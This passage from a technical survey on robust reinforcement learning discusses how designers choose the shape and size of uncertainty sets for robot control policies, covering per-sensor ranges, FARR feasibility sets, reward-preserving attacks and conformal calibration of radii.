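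Choosing the limit $L$ also requires knowledge of the task. An engineer may know that a rod wears down over months, but friction can change within one step when a robot walks from carpet onto ice. A small $L$ excludes that change even though it can happen.

### Unequal ranges for different sensors

Uncertainty sets for observations have a similar problem with shape. Most give every sensor reading the same range of error, although one reading may be an angle and another a speed. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) shows how differently these errors can affect a policy. A standard policy for the one-legged Hopper scored 3,548 without errors. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angular velocity reading reduced the score to 415, but adding 0.4 to its angle reading did no harm.

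They replace the single range with a separate range $r_i(s)$ for each reading $i$, which also depends on the robot's state $s$. They want the total range to be as large as possible while the worst attack costs the policy at most $\beta$ of its discounted return:

$$\max_r\;\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_\nu\,\big[J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\big]\le\beta$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's ordinary return and $J(\pi_\nu)$ is its return when the attacker $\nu$ alters the readings within the permitted ranges.

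Solving this problem exactly is impractical, because an attack also changes which states the robot visits later. Chen and colleagues approximate the solution as follows:

1. They average over the states the robot visits without an attack. To allow for the states an attack would lead to, they add a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, on how much it changes the policy's actions.
2. They approximate the effect of small errors with a second-order Taylor expansion. This gives each reading a slope $g_i(s)$ and a curvature.
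3. They replace the curvatures with a simpler upper bound $M_i(s)$ that treats every reading separately.

The result is a formula for each range:

$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

A program calculates the constant $\kappa$ from $\beta$ and a sample of ordinary episodes. Readings with a steep slope or a large curvature get narrow ranges.

Chen and colleagues tested policies from four learning algorithms on three simulated robots. With an equal range of 0.2 on the two-legged HalfCheetah, the largest loss under any of four attacks was 12 for one algorithm's policies and 399 for another's. With unequal ranges and $\beta=40$, the largest losses were between 22 and 44. The loss stayed within the tolerance in 77% of the 48 combinations of robot, algorithm and tolerance. The worst miss was on the two-legged Walker2d, where one algorithm's policies lost 128 with a tolerance of 40. The researchers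 also had to adjust $\alpha$ for each robot and algorithm, so the method isn't fully automatic.

The ranges are easy to interpret because an engineer can compare the error a policy tolerates with the error in a sensor's specifications. But they don't show which errors are possible. A gyroscope that often gives very wrong readings would get a narrow range if those readings made the robot fall. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial set instead gives wider ranges to parameters that affect the value more. The two methods have different purposes, since Chen and colleagues only evaluate trained policies. However, neither rule ensures that a set is realistic.

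Giving each error its own range also allows combinations of errors that no real fault would produce. One faulty sensor may distort several readings in a related way, but the attacker can choose each error independently. Chen and colleagues leave such correlations to future work.

### The price of protection

The dispute is about waste, which researchers could measure. Let $\mathcal K$ be a list of environments known to be possible, $\pi_0$ the ordinary policy and $\pi$ a robust one. Write $J_0$ for the return in the nominal environment and $J_P$ for the return in environment $P$. The price of protection is then the ordinary return lost per unit of worst-case gain:

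$$\frac{J_0(\pi_0)-J_0(\pi)}{\min_{P\in\mathcal K}J_P(\pi)-\min_{P\in\mathcal K}J_P(\pi_0)}$$

The probability of passing both gates in calm air is $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. A detour that succeeds with probability 0.47 regardless of conditions would lose 0.02 in calm air and raise the worst case from 0.45 to 0.47, so the ratio of loss to gain is 1. The detour with probability 0.4 loses 0.09 in calm air and also lowers the worst case, so it isn't worth taking.

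Goyal and Grand-Clement's results for the patient show why both methods need to be tested on the same list. When each policy's worst case is taken from its own uncertainty set, the s-rectangular policy gives up about 1.5 units of ordinary return per unit of worst-case return gained, and the factor-based policy gives up about 7.6. The s-rectangular policy gives up less, but much of its gain could be against kernels that no patient would ever have. Zouitine and colleagues test every method on the same grid of parameters, but the grid comes from a simulator and may not match any real robot.

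A better list would come from measurements of working robots, with the mass, friction, delay and wind of each case recorded together, because separate ranges for each quantity would again allow impossible combinations. Researchers would also have to train each method at several radii, because a single comparison could reflect the size of a set instead of its shape, and some sets are so large that no policy can do the task. They could then compare each result with a policy trained directly on the list. If a general set gave nearly the same worst-case gain for the same loss of ordinary return, its impossible members would do little harm.

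Even this measure would be biased against general sets, because a list of known possibilities leaves out failures that nobody has recorded. Protection against a floor collapse, for example, would count as waste if no collapse had been recorded. Researchers would need to report this measure alongside results on hidden failures.

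## Can the size of the set be chosen without domain knowledge?

Someone has to choose the size of a general set, whatever its shape, and the number rarely has a plain physical meaning. For example, an engineer can measure how slippery a wet floor is but has no instrument for measuring a KL radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) raised the calibration of a transport radius as an open question, and *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) still found only limited guidance in the literature on how much robustness to require.

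Suppose that a step can either succeed or fail. The table gives the highest probability of failure that three sets of size 0.1 allow.

| Nominal probability of failure | KL | Total variation | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A designer could use such a table to convert a radius into a failure rate, but would first have to choose which failure to look up. The KL set allows a rare fault to become eight times as likely and a common one less than one and a half times as likely, so no single row of the table describes the whole set.

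### Tuning on test disturbances

Researchers often try several sizes and keep the one that works best. Tuning in the unchanged environment usually favours the smallest set, so the trials need to include disturbances, and someone has to choose them.

Tessler and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.1$ by testing policies on Hopper with altered body masses. Their tests on other robots also included altered masses. They took the low end of the range that worked best because a larger $\alpha$ gives the adversary more control. The agent never trained on altered masses, but the researchers chose $\alpha$ after seeing how policies trained with each value performed on them.

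Choosing $\alpha$ from five values can provide at most 2.3 bits of information about the test, far too little to specify which masses will change or by how much. The tests on the other robots also replaced actions at random, a disturbance that played no part in choosing $\alpha$, and the method usually beat ordinary training there too. So the tuning doesn't explain away the results, but it does undermine the claim that the designer needed no knowledge of the disturbances, since on Hopper a value outside the narrow range performed noticeably worse.

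Other general methods have the same problem. Vinitsky and colleagues also chose the settings for their populations of adversaries using tests with changed mass and friction. Hwang and Hong treat $R$ as an input that controls how far the training and testing environments may differ, but a designer would already need to know a good deal about deployment to choose the right value.

### Excluding environments that no policy can handle

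One alternative is to set the size by what the agent could achieve. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, start from a deliberately wide range of environments and remove those in which even the best policy would do badly. Their method is called FARR. Write $\theta$ for the environment's parameters, $\Theta$ for their full range and $U(\pi,\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$. The feasible set is

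$$\mathcal F^\lambda=\Big\{\theta\in\Theta:\ \max_\pi U(\pi,\theta)\ge\lambda\Big\}$$

where $\lambda$ is a return that the designer requires.

Suppose the floor collapses with the same unknown probability $p$ under both of the robot's routes. "Forward" is then worth $9.8(1-p)$. With $\lambda=8.5$, FARR excludes every $p$ above about 0.13 without anyone having to specify that limit.

The agent and the adversary play a game over this set. The adversary picks a random mix $\sigma_\theta$ of environments, and the agent picks a random mix $\sigma_p$ of policies:

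$$\min_{\sigma_\theta}\max_{\sigma_p}\ \mathbb E\big[U(\pi,\theta)\big]\quad\text{with }\sigma_\theta\text{ restricted to }\mathcal F^\lambda$$

Nobody knows $\mathcal F^\lambda$ beforehand, so the program replaces the restriction with a penalty. If the adversary picks an infeasible environment, the agent receives a large constant reward $C$ whatever it does, and the adversary loses the same amount.

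Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, without knowing which. The right-hand cabinet is locked, and the robot receives a penalty for a failed attempt. In the ordinary robust game, the adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns not to try. With $\lambda=1$ and $C=500$, the adversary instead puts the bowl in the middle cabinet, which is awkward to reach but open, and the robot learns to fetch it.

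To solve larger games, they use an existing method called Policy Space Response Oracles, which builds up a list of policies and a list of environments:

1. The program calculates the return of every listed policy in every listed environment, with the penalty applied, and finds the mixes that neither player would want to change.
2. It trains a new policy against the adversary's current mix and adds it to the list.
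3. It draws three new environments at random. For each one it trains a separate policy in that environment alone, to estimate the best achievable return and so decide whether the environment is feasible.
4. It returns to the first step.

In a grid task called Lava World, the agent searches a small platform for a goal it can't see. Each step carries a penalty of 1, stepping into the surrounding lava carries a penalty of 15 and ends the episode, and the adversary may put the goal in the lava. With ordinary worst-case training, the agent learned to jump straight into the lava, since a long search would bring a larger total penalty. It learned the same behaviour with domain randomisation, because most possible goals were in the lava. With FARR at $\lambda=-10$, it learned to search the platform.

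The other tests used three simulated robots, with an adversary that controlled the distribution of horizontal forces on the torso. Lanier and colleagues tried three values of the threshold $\lambda$ for each robot and recorded the worst return among the feasible settings in a grid of 121. Ordinary worst-case training failed in every case because the adversary always chose forces that no policy could withstand. FARR trained robust agents at every $\lambda$. Domain randomisation and a method based on regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) worked at some values of $\lambda$ but left the agent vulnerable at others.

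These tests favour FARR by using the same $\lambda$ for training and scoring, so they show little about how a wrong threshold would affect performance. A person also still decided that the disturbance would be a horizontal push. The feasibility check depends on how well the separate policy is trained. If that policy fails to learn a hard but solvable environment, FARR removes the environment from the set.

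Lanier and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda$ to the lowest average return that an agent would get in deployment if it acted optimally in each environment. Estimating that return requires knowing roughly how bad deployment can get. They also suggest a choice that requires less knowledge, which is to set $\lambda$ to the return below which the designer doesn't care how the agent behaves, if there is one. For example, a designer might not care what a warehouse robot does when it has no open path to its shelf. But designers often do care, because a robot that can't finish its task can still avoid falling on someone.

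The final policy also isn't guaranteed to earn $\lambda$. Suppose one of the robot's two routes has collapsed and the robot can't tell which. The best policy for each case earns at least 8, so both environments are feasible at $\lambda=8$. But the most that a single policy can guarantee for both cases is about 4.4, by going forward 45% of the time. An older approach, which *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) describes as "satisficing", avoids this gap by using the largest set for which one decision still meets the target in the worst case. The user again has to supply the target.

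### Preserving a share of the achievable return

A single limit on the size of disturbances for the whole task may be too strict in one place and too loose in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover from badly corrupted observations, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing impossible. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent learns nothing useful from failing there every time.

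They therefore let the strength of the attack vary from state to state. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}$ be the best achievable value of an action without any attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ its best achievable value under the strongest attack in some outer set. An attack is permitted if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

$$Q\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}+k\,(Q_{\text{nom}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

where $k$ is the share of the gap to preserve. (The paper calls it $\alpha$.) If an action is worth 100 normally and 20 under the strongest attack, then $k=0.6$ rules out every attack that would push its value below 68.

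The share also determines when the agent gives up a better route for a safer one. If the riskier action is better by $d$ in normal conditions and worse by $D$ under the strongest attack, the agent switches roughly when

$$D>\frac{k}{1-k}\,d$$

At $k=0.6$, the safer action has to gain 1.5 times as much in the worst case as it loses under normal conditions. This comparison depends on the outer set. If the outer set is so large that the strongest attack ruins every action equally, $D$ is 0 and the agent never changes its route. The designer therefore has to supply the radius as well as $k$.

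The deep-learning version trains a critic to predict the return for each size of attack. At every step, the program finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that preserves the required share, using a slowly updated copy of the current policy for the check. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit but occasionally well above it.

Schott and colleagues tested this on one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, with attacks on its observations and three training runs per setting. Shares between 0.3 and 0.7 produced policies that stayed robust across a wide range of attack sizes, and 0.6 was best. The policy trained with 0.6 also got more reward than policies trained with a fixed or uniformly random attack size, both with and without attacks.

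The fixed-size policies are the clearest evidence here that a wrong radius hurts performance. Each did well against attacks of about the size it had trained on, but not against much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, so a designer who can't choose a radius may do better to randomize it during training than to guess.

However, the researchers chose the outer limit of 0.3, the occasional maximum of 0.5 and the share of 0.6 by comparing which values did best under the attacks in question. A share has no units, so it might carry over to other tasks more easily than FARR's $\lambda$, but tests on one robot can't show whether it does. Schott and colleagues leave attacks on the dynamics to future work.

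### Setting the radius from held-out data

Statisticians have a way to choose a radius that requires no interpretation of the number at all. In one-shot robust optimisation, someone makes a single decision, such as how much stock to order, before seeing an outcome. A model predicts the outcome, and the uncertainty set is a ball around the prediction. Conformal prediction sets the ball's radius using $n$ past examples that the model didn't train on:

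1. For each example, calculate the distance between the prediction and the true outcome.
2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Use the distance in position $(n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, as the radius.

The next outcome then falls inside the ball with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. This is because exchangeability makes the new distance equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. With 19 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is the largest of the 19 distances. With fewer examples, no finite radius guarantees this probability.

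The user still has to choose $\delta$. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, object that people usually settle on 95% coverage by convention, and they reverse the calculation. For each candidate radius, they bound the chance that the outcome falls outside the set. If $m$ of the $n$ held-out outcomes do, the bound is

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}$$

so 4 misses in 49 examples give 10%. A similar formula bounds the regret, here the extra cost compared with a decision made in full knowledge of the outcome. The user sees both bounds for every radius and picks a compromise. Because picking a radius from the data makes its bounds look better than they are, the program recalculates them on a second batch of examples.

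In simulated linear programming, stock ordering, investment and route-finding problems, three standard methods that aim for 95% coverage kept misses rare but led to high regret. Zhou and Zhu's method found radii close to the best compromise between the two. Which compromise is best depends on a stated preference between misses and regret, which can't be learned from the data.

A coverage target also doesn't indicate how large the set will have to be. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) keeps doubling the largest radius until the robust guarantee holds often enough. The doubling always ends in its stock-ordering test, because at the maximum radius the buyer orders for the highest possible demand.

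### From one decision to many

A robot makes thousands of decisions, and an error at any step can ruin the episode. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which calibrates the errors of a learned world model, therefore divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ by the number of steps $T$. With $\delta=0.05$ and 100 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.0005, and a finite radius requires at least 1,999 held-out transitions instead of 19. Collecting that many is feasible in a simulator and often on a real robot.

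Exchangeability is harder to get because a policy influences which states it visits. Once engineers train a new policy on the calibrated set, the robot may visit states where the old data are sparse and the model's errors are larger. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which predicts the range of a policy's returns, reweights past data and draws them in random order, but this only approximates exchangeability.

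Seo and Bajcsy offer the best answer so far to the complaint that nobody can judge whether a KL radius is suitable. Their method chooses the radius so that the set contains the true next latent state with a stated probability, and the designer never has to interpret the radius itself. The guarantee again assumes that the calibration and deployment data are exchangeable.

If deployment differs from the calibration data, the designer again has to choose a radius. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes an extension that keeps its coverage under such a shift by enlarging the prediction sets, but the designer has to supply a limit $\sigma$ on the statistical distance between the calibration and test distributions. If that distance is measured in total variation, coverage can fall by at most $\sigma$, so a designer who wants 95% coverage and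 expects a shift of up to 0.03 should calibrate for 98%. With a shift of up to 0.1, even perfect coverage in the calibration data guarantees only 90% in deployment.

The alternative is to collect calibration data from deployment, or from somewhere like it. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses data from environments that look similar, so a vehicle could use data from some icy roads to estimate how uncertain its motion will be on another. This works when the hazard is visible, but it can fail when a hazardous surface looks like a safe one, as a rotten floor can look like a sound one.

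A company with many robots could also treat each site as one example. Engineers would measure how far the transitions at each of 19 sites depart from the simulator and use the largest departure as the radius. If a twentieth site comes from the same pool, it lies inside the set with probability at least 95%. This comes close to choosing a radius without domain knowledge, because nobody has to list the causes of the departures. But the company needs robots at 19 sites before it can set the radius, and the guarantee no longer holds if it expands into cold stores.

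### One number or a list of ranges

Tessler and colleagues are right that a single number is easier to tune. Trying five values of $\alpha$ takes five sets of training runs. With three physical parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, trying five values per limit gives 15,625 ($5^6$) combinations.

The values in a list of parameter ranges are usually easier to judge without tuning than a KL radius. A specialist who knows the site can say that friction will stay between 0.4 and 0.9, and a colleague can check this with a measurement, but neither can say whether a KL radius should be 0.05 or 0.5. The advantage is smaller for parameters that exist only in the simulator, such as the motor controller's gain that Zhang and colleagues found hard to randomise, and it disappears for causes nobody has thought of.

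A designer can also set the size by specifying a required return, a share of return or a coverage probability. Each is a single number, like a distance, but people who know nothing about statistical distances can have sensible opinions about it. The owner of a delivery robot, for example, may know how many failed deliveries would make it useless. This is knowledge of the task's purpose, which is much easier to get than knowledge of what will go wrong. None of these numbers completely removes the need for knowledge of what will go wrong, since FARR needs a family of disturbances, the reward-preserving method needs an outer set, and conformal calibration needs representative data.

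### Testing a rule fixed in advance

Supporters of general sets could settle the matter by publishing a rule for the size and then leaving it alone. The rule might be $\alpha=0.1$, or 60% of the achievable return, or 95% coverage on held-out data. Other researchers would apply it to unrelated tasks, such as walking, stock ordering and drug dosing, without seeing the test disturbances and without adjusting anything. For each task they would calculate

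$$\frac{J_{\text{rule}}-J_0}{J_{\text{best}}-J_0}$$

Here $J_{\text{rule}}$ is the return under the test disturbances with the rule's size, $J_0$ is the return from ordinary training, and $J_{\text{best}}$ is the return with the best size in hindsight. A score of 1 means that knowing the disturbances would not have improved the choice, and a negative score means that the rule did worse than ordinary training. Tasks in which no size helps would have to be reported separately, because the ratio is meaningless there. Specialists would set their own ranges for the same tasks, also without seeing the tests, to show whether their judgement beats the rule.

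The closest thing to such a test is the reuse of Hopper's $\alpha=0.1$ on other tasks. This value worked well on most of Tessler and colleagues' other robots, but badly on InvertedPendulum and in Nie and colleagues' later comparison. These tasks are all similar simulated control problems, so a rule that is unreliable across them is unlikely to work for a pharmacy.
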